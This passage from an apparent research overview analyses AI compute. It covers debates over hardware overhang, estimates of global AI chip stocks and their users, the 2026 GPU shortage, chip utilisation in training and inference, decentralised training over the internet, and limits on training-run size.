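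A new approach would also have to suit existing chips. Graphics chips are very good at multiplying large blocks of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. Hippke points out that if human-level AI depends on a new type of hardware, older machines may be useless for it, and the overhang shrinks until factories have made enough of the new type.

### Why better algorithms may need more compute

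Byrnes takes much of his evidence from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, including Neil Thompson, but they draw a very different lesson from it. They compared older and newer model designs at several sizes and concluded that the most valuable improvements cut the compute needed by a larger factor in larger training runs. Better algorithms and more compute are then what economists call complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. On this view, a developer cannot count on better algorithms to make up for a shortage of chips.

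Complementarity between algorithms and compute affects both the discovery of new methods and their use. Suppose a method saves a factor of 1.2 in a run of 10^20 FLOP, and the saving doubles each time compute grows tenfold. At 10^26 FLOP it saves a factor of 77. A developer with enough chips for the larger run benefits greatly, while a university with only enough for the smaller one gains little. Gundlach and colleagues argue that algorithmic progress has therefore helped the biggest developers most.

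If nobody had enough chips for runs above 10^20 FLOP, researchers who tried the method would see a small gain, not obviously better than what they could get by adjusting the settings of the old one, and they might well drop it. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods do worse than the old ones in small runs but better in large ones. Researchers who could run only small trials would reject all of these.

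Something like this happened in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been following a faulty rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. The rule, from 2020, was wrong partly because it was based on experiments with small models. Byrnes suggests that the correction took so long because the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs.

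The pattern may extend beyond language models. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson and colleagues (2022) collected detailed records from five areas of computing, including chess, and concluded that progress in many areas depends on exponential growth in computing power. This does not hold everywhere, since better algorithms contributed much more than extra hardware to the gains on the linear-programming benchmark.

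If complementarity holds for AI, a shortage of chips or electricity, or a legal limit on training runs, would slow improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues present this as a correction to forecasts that assume efficiency will keep rising smoothly at any level of compute.

People who expect compute to limit automated AI research reason in the same way. If AI systems let a developer produce 100 times as many ideas with the same number of chips, the developer could test them all only by giving each trial a hundredth of the compute, and small trials miss ideas that work best at scale. If the developer kept trials at their original size, 99 out of 100 ideas would go untested. Either way, progress would speed up by much less than a factor of 100.

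How much less depends on whether good judgement can replace experiments. An AI researcher might predict which ideas will fail, stop bad runs early or learn more from each result. Patel's point that the transformer had to prove itself at larger and larger scales suggests that judgement can do only part of the job. (Models of this feedback between AI and AI research differ a good deal in how far they let researchers substitute for compute.)

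The complementarity argument is a weaker reason to think that today's chips allow no large saving. A method whose benefit grows with scale is worth the most to those who already have a great deal of compute, and the largest developers now own more than a million H100-equivalents. If somebody found another improvement as important as the transformer tomorrow, these developers could gain a lot from it without waiting for new data centres, and would need more chips only to increase the gain further. To rule out a large saving on existing hardware, someone would have to show that researchers could not discover such a method with the chips they have.

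We cannot settle that question from history, because compute has grown throughout the period of rapid progress. Researchers have had strong reasons to look for methods that make good use of bigger machines, but little reason to find out how much compute they could save on a fixed number of chips. Christiano noticed the same bias in chess, where testing programs on old hardware understates how much software could improve on that hardware, because programmers stopped working on that problem years ago.

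### The questions that divide the four views

Sutton and Jones expect developers to find uses for more compute, while Ord and Hooker expect each increase to buy less. Byrnes expects a method that needs hardly any compute, and Gundlach and colleagues expect good methods to need more. Much of the disagreement comes down to a few factual questions:

- Do large numbers of AI chips stand idle? If developers use nearly all of them, a better program can't simply move onto spare hardware and has to compete with work that people already pay for.
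- How much of a chip's rated speed do training and inference reach?
- How much better does a model become when a developer spends ten times as much compute on it? Ord's case depends on the gains being too small to justify the cost, in reinforcement learning and long reasoning as well as pre-training.
- How quickly does the compute needed for a given capability fall, and how much of the fall comes from algorithms, from data and from larger runs? Algorithms that save as much in small runs as in large ones would count against Gundlach and colleagues.
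- Could software keep improving at its recent pace if the number of chips stopped growing? Gundlach and colleagues expect it to slow substantially.
- Is there a way of learning that needs hundreds or thousands of times less compute than today's methods? Byrnes thinks so because of the brain.

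## How much AI hardware exists and who uses it

Data centre operators don't publish how much of the time their AI chips are in use, but most of the indirect evidence suggests that the chips are busy. In early 2026, for example, customers were competing to rent chips of a design more than three years old. The hardware that deep learning leaves unused is in homes and offices, where it is much harder to use.

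### The number of chips

Epoch AI estimates chip sales from the manufacturers' financial reports and converts them into H100-equivalents. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. The estimates are moderately uncertain for Nvidia, which supplies most of the compute. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold between 580,000 and 797,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2024. The estimates for China's Huawei are much less certain.

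Not all of these chips were running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and said later that year that it had cut this to weeks. The gap between sale and use may be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale before the chips reach a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if the gap is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

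Up to 40% of all the AI compute ever sold may have been in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished buildings. This is mostly a side effect of growth, because when sales rise this quickly, the last few months' deliveries are a large part of the total. Better software would not get that hardware installed any sooner.

You's figure for annual growth in the compute sold each quarter is 2.5-fold, a doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI reports that growth was faster in 2023, about sixfold, after ChatGPT's release. An older Epoch AI figure, a doubling of total capacity every seven months, included that surge. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and buyers may just be between generations of Nvidia chips. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million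 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of all the AI compute the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

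### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent them from cloud companies, so Epoch AI estimates use separately from ownership. These are its figures for five leading developers in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
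| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the compute in operation if chips take one quarter to install and about half if they take two.

The estimate for OpenAI has the best support, because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, and divides the power by what each type draws. By this estimate, OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million. As a check, Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported spending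 on cloud computing by rental prices and got 1.64 million.

The other figures are less certain. Anthropic's comes largely from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much power Anthropic had. For Google DeepMind, the analysts had to guess what share of Google's chips the laboratory receives, and they estimated between about a third and two thirds.

Most of the other chips seem to be in use too. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Google's models for companies. At Meta, roughly half went to recommender systems in 2025. These programs choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram, and they are also large transformers. Smaller developers use some of the remaining compute, as do companies that run freely downloadable language models or build models for video, robotics and biology. Epoch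 AI does not attempt a full breakdown, so some of the remaining chips could be idle.

A language-model developer must therefore outbid an advertising business or another AI company to get these chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing so, and their compute has grown faster than the world's. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as factories make chips.

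### The shortage of 2026

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Many people had expected rents to fall in late 2025, as Nvidia delivered large numbers of its newer Blackwell chips. Some customers renewed contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left.

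SemiAnalysis helps customers find chips to rent, so it benefits from a busy market, but other observers also reported rising rents. Tunguz, an investor, reported in April that Blackwell rents had risen 48% in two months. Demand was one cause. Another was a sharp rise in the price of memory chips, which SemiAnalysis says led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new data centres.

Developers also began to ration their services. Anthropic lowered its usage limits at peak hours. OpenAI decided to close its video app, Sora, to free compute for programming and business products, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. The consultancy BCG describes a wider move from flat subscriptions to charging by use, which Anthropic linked to the shortage.

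When SpaceXAI had chips to spare, it agreed to rent them to another AI developer, Anthropic. The deal covers the entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year.

Use of language models was growing faster than the capacity to run them. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jing (2026), in *Zettabyte urges new standard for quality AI compute as demand surges*, reports that the number of tokens Google handles each month rose 330-fold in two years, from about 9.7 trillion to more than 3.2 quadrillion. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand grows about 10-fold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a fixed model grows 3.4-fold. Li later found 4.6-fold growth for AI agents, which still leaves a gap, though a smaller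 one.

Yet the same Epoch AI analysis gives a reason to doubt that chips were scarce in absolute terms. Nvidia's Blackwell chips make up about 40% of the world's AI compute. The analysts calculated that if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable model with a trillion parameters, they could write 20 billion tokens a second on requests of 8,000 tokens each. All the world's providers were processing an estimated 5 billion a second, including the tokens their models only read. In principle, fewer than half the chips could have handled all the traffic. But their capacity falls to 500 million tokens a second when requests are 128,000 tokens long, a length that a long programming session can easily exceed.

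Both findings can be true. The chips that answer questions are also in demand for training models, running experiments and choosing advertisements, so they can be scarce even if they could in principle answer every question. Demand also varies over the day. Anthropic offered customers incentives to work outside peak hours, which suggests that it had some capacity to spare at quiet times. And a chip that somebody has rented may still spend part of the day waiting for its next job. (How much of its rated speed it reaches when it does have work is a separate question.)

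The shortage of AI chips seems to have lasted. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated in November, still describes demand as exceeding supply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025.

### Why a final training run needs so few of them

A developer that found a much better training method could use it on chips taken from its own experiments, so it would not necessarily have to rent more. Those experiments use far more compute than the run that produces a finished model.

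Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final training runs of models it released. The figure was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The companies spent the rest on trial runs, model-generated training text, and unreleased models.

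These percentages are shares of spending. The final runs' share of the arithmetic is probably somewhat higher, because chips doing research spend more time waiting between runs or recovering from failed jobs. The estimate for MiniMax is also uncertain, because about 40% of its training cost comes from one video model whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess.

Serving customers also takes a large part of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference. OpenAI's split that year was about even. If a tenth of OpenAI's research compute still went to final training runs, those runs used about 5% of its total compute.

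If OpenAI had instead put all 1.74 million H100-equivalents into one run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run would have used about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. By AI Impacts' policy definition, this is an overhang of an order of magnitude. But OpenAI would have had to turn away its customers for three months and link chips across many data centres. It would also have had to stop the experiments that show which methods are worth using in a large run, so it would have built the model with methods it already trusted.

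Denain and Wu suggest that companies trailing the leaders can skip some of this exploration by copying what has worked. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to tell whether it is right.

A training run the size of the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, is now small enough to be an experiment, and a single site can do many of them. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do 23 such runs every month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. Lee expected Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site in Memphis, to more than double those numbers by the end of 2026. Colossus 2 has since become the largest AI data centre, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has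 been doubling every seven months.

### Training on home and office computers

Many graphics chips made for video games sit idle most of the day. They could in principle train a model together over the internet, but home connections are far too slow for the usual training method.

In ordinary training, each machine holds a copy of the model, processes its own batch of text and calculates how to adjust every parameter. The machines then exchange and average their adjustments to keep the copies identical before the next batch. In a data centre, fast cables carry these exchanges, but a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, at home speeds, each exchange would take about eight days for DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. Training requires about 235,000 exchanges,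 so it would take about 5,000 years.

The main solution is to exchange adjustments less often. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues showed, with a method called DiLoCo, that each machine can train alone for up to 500 batches and then share only the total change in its parameters. This cuts communication 500-fold and reduces the 5,000 years to ten. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of the usual 32 cuts communication by another factor of eight, which reduces the time to a little over a year. Machines can also send only the largest changes, or send one part of the model while they keep training.

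These shortcuts make learning less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Splitting a run across eight groups of machines wastes about a third of the compute. Epoch AI extrapolates that with 10,000 groups, reaching the same model quality would take six times as much compute as in a data centre.

Memory is another obstacle, since a home graphics card cannot hold a copy of a large model. The company Pluralis Research gives each machine only a few of the model's layers and has the machines pass compressed results to one another. It has trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on volunteers' computers. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across machines, because much of the work is generating answers, which each machine can do alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 machines or groups of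 machines to train its model INTELLECT-2.

By the end of 2025, the largest pre-training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. One of these runs produced Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters. The machines ran independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged results for 7 minutes. INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as a much smaller model that a conventional developer trained with similar compute at around the same time. At the start of 2026, Covenant AI was training a model with 72 billion parameters on the largest active network Epoch AI found. That network was about 300 times slower than the Atlanta data centre.

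Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued, the two would meet in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks slow connections can be overcome and that gathering enough machines will be harder. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulates proteins for medical research. It peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the rated speed of only about 2,400 H100s. If it could have trained a model at that speed, it would have matched GPT-4's training compute in 100 days.

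Paying people attracts far more hardware. Bitcoin miners, who are paid to run their machines, have equipment worth about $30 billion. Spending that much on AI hardware would allow a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But a company with that much money can build its own data centres and avoid the losses from slow connections. Epoch AI therefore expects smaller groups to remain the ones training over the internet, and does not expect their runs to catch up with the largest ones this decade.

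## How much of a chip's rated speed software reaches

Counts of H100-equivalents are based on each chip's rated speed, but chips rarely do that much useful work, even when running a job. Utilisation, the share of the rated speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs, is around 35% to 45% in large training runs. It can fall below 1% when a chip generates text for a single user.

### Calculating it for one model

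Calculating utilisation starts with the amount of arithmetic the training required. The usual rule is six operations per active parameter per token. When the model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to work out how to adjust the parameters, which adds about four operations per parameter.

The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which have the same rated arithmetic speed as H100s.

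The arithmetic the model needed was 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The chip time comes to 9.6 billion seconds, in which the chips could have done about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed. Utilisation was therefore about 35%. (The rule leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones, so the true figure is slightly higher.)

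The share of its rated speed that a chip reaches depends on which rating is used. DeepSeek did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, and the chip's 8-bit rating is twice its 16-bit rating. Against the 8-bit rating, the same run reached only 17%. The table below uses 16-bit ratings throughout.

| Model | Year of report | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Nvidia V100s | 21% |
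| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 Google TPU v4s | 46% |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | Up to about 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 35% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2025 | 32,000 Nvidia chips | 39% |

The first two figures come from *PaLM* (2022), in which Chowdhery and colleagues at Google reported their own model's utilisation and calculated GPT-3's for comparison. Meta published the range for Llama 3. In April 2025 it reported 390 trillion FLOP/s per chip while training Llama 4 Behemoth. That is 39% of the 16-bit rating if the chips were H100s, as they were for the smaller Llama 4 models. Behemoth's training also used 8-bit numbers, for which the H100's rating is higher, and it reached about 20% of that rating.

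Utilisation doubled between GPT-3 and PaLM and has not clearly risen since. Engineers may have kept improving their software even so. Behemoth ran on five times as many chips as PaLM, and high utilisation is harder to reach when a run is spread over more chips.

The definition excludes repeated calculations from PaLM's figure. Google's chips were doing arithmetic at 58% of their rated speed, but they calculated some intermediate results twice because they did not have enough memory to keep them all.

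### Where the rest goes in training

A chip holds a model's parameters in memory beside the processor and has to copy them into the processor before using them. Whether this copying slows the chip down depends on how many operations it does with each number it moves. Multiplying two square matrices with *d* rows takes about 2*d*^3 operations but moves only 3*d*^2 numbers. The chip therefore does more than 6,000 operations for each number it moves when the matrices have 10,000 rows, but only about 67 when they have 100.

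An H100 can move 3.35 terabytes a second, or about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers, so it needs roughly 600 operations per number to run at its rated speed. The large matrices easily provide that, but the small ones would limit the chip to about a ninth of its rated speed. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (2024) says the delay from moving data is negligible when the matrices have more than about 10 million entries in total, partly because good software can fetch the next numbers while the chip works on the current ones.

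Language models have large matrices, but developers have to cut them up to share the work among thousands of chips. They divide a training run in four main ways, each of which makes chips wait for one another:

- In data parallelism, groups of chips process different text and have to combine their adjustments before each update, as in training over the internet but with much faster links.
- In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. If a whole batch of text goes through at once, every chip but one is idle. Developers therefore send it through in small pieces, though some chips still wait at the beginning and end.
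- In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix. They have to combine results after every one or two multiplications, so developers use it only over the fastest links.
- In expert parallelism, different chips hold different experts, and each token's data has to travel to the right ones and back.

Developers usually combine these methods. Falcon-180B's training run used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. The chip count is the product of all three numbers, but the data each method moves grows only with the number of ways that method splits the work. Using several methods moderately therefore takes less communication than using one heavily.

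Failures also waste time. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, or about one every three hours. A single broken chip can stop thousands of others, because they need its results. Engineers then replace it and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Even so, Meta says the run was making progress more than 90% of the time.

Failures therefore explain only a small part of the gap between rated and achieved speed, and reported figures may not include them. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the model. Dividing the arithmetic needed for training by what the chips could have done in that time gives 35%, slightly below the range Meta reported. Lost time and later stages of training could account for the difference.

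### Writing one token at a time

When a chatbot answers a question, the model first processes all the tokens of the prompt together, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic with each parameter it fetches. The model then has to produce the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before, and the chip fetches the parameters again for each token.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a simple formula for a model on one chip. The time per token is the larger of these two:

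reading time = bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory speed

arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × conversations ÷ rated speed

An H100 running a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, has to read 16 gigabytes from memory to generate each token, which takes 4.8 milliseconds. For a single conversation, the arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle 99.7% of the time. Programming the same calculation more cleverly would barely help, because the chip is already reading memory as fast as it can.

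The main remedy is *batching*, which means serving many conversations at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. Three hundred conversations need 300 times as much arithmetic as one but no more reading, and at that number the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Adding more conversations beyond that slows everybody's answers without making them cheaper. The break-even number is the same for a model of any size, because both times are proportional to the number of parameters.

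Smaller number formats reduce the amount of data the chip has to read. If each parameter takes 4 bits, the reading time falls to 1.2 milliseconds, and a lone user gets answers up to four times as fast. If the arithmetic units still run at their 16-bit speed, the provider needs only about 75 conversations to keep them busy.

These sums leave out the attention cache, or KV cache, where a transformer stores lists of numbers called keys and values for every token it has read or written in a conversation. Storing them means it does not have to recalculate them for each new token. Each conversation has its own cache, so batching does not reduce the amount of cache data the chip has to read per conversation.

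Epoch AI's analysis of whether the world is running short of compute includes the cache in an example of Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters at 4 bits each, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each request has 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so it needs about 868 milliseconds to read the parameters 1,000 times, however many people it is serving. Each request adds about 0.5 milliseconds for its cache and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic.

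| Conversations at once | Memory time (ms) | Arithmetic time (ms) | Time the arithmetic units are busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 869 | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 918 | 150 | 16% |
| 870 | 1,303 | 1,305 | 100% |

The table assumes that the rack reads some people's prompts while it writes answers for others. Reading needs mostly arithmetic and writing needs mostly memory, so doing both at once makes good use of both. A provider can instead run the two jobs on different chips. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* cites a design Nvidia announced in 2025 that does this to make better use of arithmetic and memory without raising the rated speed of either.

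The example works only because Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache. It stores roughly 500 numbers per token in each layer, while the full keys and values for its 64 attention heads would take more than 16,000, about 30 times as many. Without compression, each conversation would add about 16 milliseconds of memory time but at most 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, so no number of conversations could keep the arithmetic units busy. Compression makes attention require three or four times as much arithmetic when the model is writing, but the chips have spare arithmetic capacity at that stage.

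Another technique, *speculative decoding*, uses a small model to guess the next few tokens. The large model checks all the guesses at once, reading its parameters only once, and keeps those that match what it would have generated. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of text generation for a given number of conversations but raises total output only 1.6- to 2-fold, because it doesn't speed up prompt processing. It stops helping once arithmetic speed is the limit.

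All these calculations assume perfect hardware and software. To correct for that, Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6. The best fit was 65% of the rated arithmetic speed, 30% of the rated memory speed and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With these values, the estimated output of a full rack fell from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

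A busy, well-run service could therefore reach about 60% of the rated speed, more than a typical training run does, though many services are probably well below that. The uncorrected formula overestimated the speed of the test runs by a factor of five on average, and was most accurate for the runs with the highest output.

### Paying for speed

Providers sometimes accept low utilisation to give users faster answers. They spread the model over more chips so that each has fewer parameters to read. But the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes longer as more chips take part.

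In a simple version of Erdil's model, the time chips spend waiting for messages from each other grows with the square root of the number of chips. Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, runs fastest on about 26 H100s at two bytes per parameter, and adding more chips would slow it down. At that number, the chips produce a token every 4.2 milliseconds, or nearly 240 a second for each user, and spend 2.6 of those milliseconds waiting for messages.

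This arrangement takes more than twice as much chip time per token as the cheapest one. A provider that chooses it accepts lower utilisation because customers will pay for speed, so the lower figure is not evidence of poor software.

### Why capacity for agents grew faster than compute

AI agents need more memory than ordinary chatbots do. An agent fixing a program might go through dozens of rounds of reading a file, running a test and thinking about the result. At each step it needs nearly everything it has seen so far, so the system keeps the cache and reuses it. This saves the arithmetic of reading the same text again, but the caches become very large. SemiAnalysis describes providers moving caches between machines, sending each conversation to whichever machine already holds its cache, and storing the overflow in slower memory or on disks.

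Rated arithmetic speed is therefore a poor guide to how many agents a chip can run. In November 2026, Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* introduced the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by FLOP/s. Li got the 4.6-fold growth in one year by applying the index to Epoch AI's records of chip sales. Compute, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold, so the world's average unit of rated speed became about 1.8 times (4.6 / 2.6) as useful for running agents.

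Li attributes this largely to newer chips and expects the growth to slow. In older data from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory speed every 4.1 years, a lag that engineers call the memory wall. But recently memory speed has grown faster across the world's stock of chips, by 4.1-fold a year in total compared with 3.4-fold for arithmetic speed, Epoch AI estimates in its analysis of the compute shortage.

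Newer systems also connect more chips with fast links. Nvidia says that, per megawatt, a rack of 72 GB300s can produce up to 15 times the output of a server with eight H200s when running agents on one large model, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. These are the seller's best cases. The parameters of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, and eight H200s have only 1.1 terabytes of memory. The older servers therefore have to split the model between them and communicate over slower connections, which would explain much of the difference.

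Much of the gap between a chip's rated speed and the speed software reaches therefore comes from an imbalance in the chip rather than from the software. Programmers can work around slow memory, as with the compressed cache, but manufacturers can also build chips with faster memory.

### How many chips one training run can use

A developer with millions of chips can't necessarily use them all to train one model in a reasonable time. More chips can share the work if each training step uses a larger batch of text, but larger batches don't always help.

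The text in a batch is a sample of the training data, so the adjustment computed from it is partly noise. Doubling a small batch removes much of the noise, so the model can learn as much in fewer steps. Once most of the noise is gone, doubling the batch again doubles the arithmetic per step but hardly reduces the number of steps. Researchers call the size at which this happens the *critical batch size*. It increases as a model's loss falls, so larger models, which reach lower loss, can use larger batches.

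If the batch stops growing, adding chips gives each one a smaller share of every training step. Each chip then works on smaller pieces of the matrices and spends more of its time moving data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that utilisation in a three-month training run would begin to fall substantially at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, all of them active.

A developer willing to waste chips could go further, until it reached what Epoch AI calls the latency wall, where extra chips no longer help. Even short messages between chips take time, and a training step cannot finish until its messages arrive. Suppose a model has 120 layers, and the chips exchange results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. At 9 microseconds per exchange, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so three months allows about 1.8 billion steps. With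 4 million tokens per batch, as for GPT-3, those steps cover about 7 × 10^15 tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of nearly 400 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train.

The lower limit depends heavily on the critical batch size. A few days before Epoch AI published its analysis, Zhang and colleagues reported that this size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. Under their formula, utilisation does not begin to fall until about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, more than 100 times the original estimate, and a run on 300 trillion tokens could use batches of more than 100 million tokens.

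Epoch AI considers bigger batches the most promising way past the limits. Models with fewer layers would also help, because each step would involve fewer exchanges, but researchers know little about how much this would reduce quality. Shorter message delays would help too, but they have improved more slowly than any other important hardware feature since 2017. Developers could also train a large model on less text, but that would waste compute in another way.

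The lower limit, 2 × 10^28 FLOP, is 40 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run. Reaching it in 90 days at 40% utilisation would take about 6.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, the largest data centre, has 1.5 million. If training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, a developer would reach the limit in late 2027.

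Electricity may be the tighter constraint after that. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimated that the 1- to 5-gigawatt sites people were discussing for 2030 could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. If Zhang and colleagues are right about batches, a developer with one such site would reach the site's power limit well before it ran out of ways to divide the work.

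The estimates for batches and messages assume chips like the H100. They also apply to a single training run, so a developer that reached the limit could use its other chips to run experiments, serve customers or train a second model.

### What full use would be worth

Behemoth's training would have gone 2.6 times as fast at the ceiling of 100% of the chips' rated speed, and 1.5 times as fast at a more realistic 60%. The compute of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so perfect training software would provide about the same gain as one year's growth in sales.

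Smaller number formats raise the maximum speed somewhat. Behemoth reached about 20% of its chips' 8-bit rating, so reaching the full rating would make it about five times faster, and newer chips have still higher ratings for 4-bit arithmetic. But halving the number of bits at best doubles the speed, and 4 bits can be halved only twice more. Less precise numbers can also make a model worse.

When a model writes text for a single conversation, the chip reaches only 0.2% or 0.3% of its rated speed. Large providers have already closed most of that gap by batching, which means processing many users' conversations together. The remaining gain is available mainly to people who run a model for themselves, and they would need hundreds of other users to achieve it.

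A higher figure isn't always better, either. By the six-operation rule, Llama 3 405B took more than 11 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek found to be at least as good on most tests. Llama 3's utilisation was slightly higher, partly because a model that uses all its parameters for every token is easier to spread across chips. The few percentage points it gained were trivial beside the extra arithmetic. (Speed records for training small models mix the two effects, since the winners use both faster code and better methods.)

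### The hardware lottery

A program can make full use of a chip and still take the wrong approach, as Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). In her terms, a research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Deep learning itself went decades without suitable hardware. Researchers had worked out its main ideas by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors did the arithmetic mostly in sequence and were too slow for large networks. Graphics chips, designed for video games, happened to suit these networks. Hooker compares two projects that trained networks to recognise cats, among other things. Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

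Manufacturers now design chips for large matrix multiplications because transformers rely on them, and researchers prefer methods that use such multiplications because the chips do them quickly. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, which were hard to test at a useful size because their operations ran poorly on existing chips.

We can estimate this handicap from the H100's memory speed. If a learning method did one multiplication and one addition with each 16-bit number it fetched, as a language model does when writing for one user, it would reach about 0.3% of the chip's rated speed. To train as quickly as a transformer running at 40%, it would have to need about 120 times less arithmetic. A method that needed 50 times less would be a remarkable discovery, but it would still train more slowly than the transformer.

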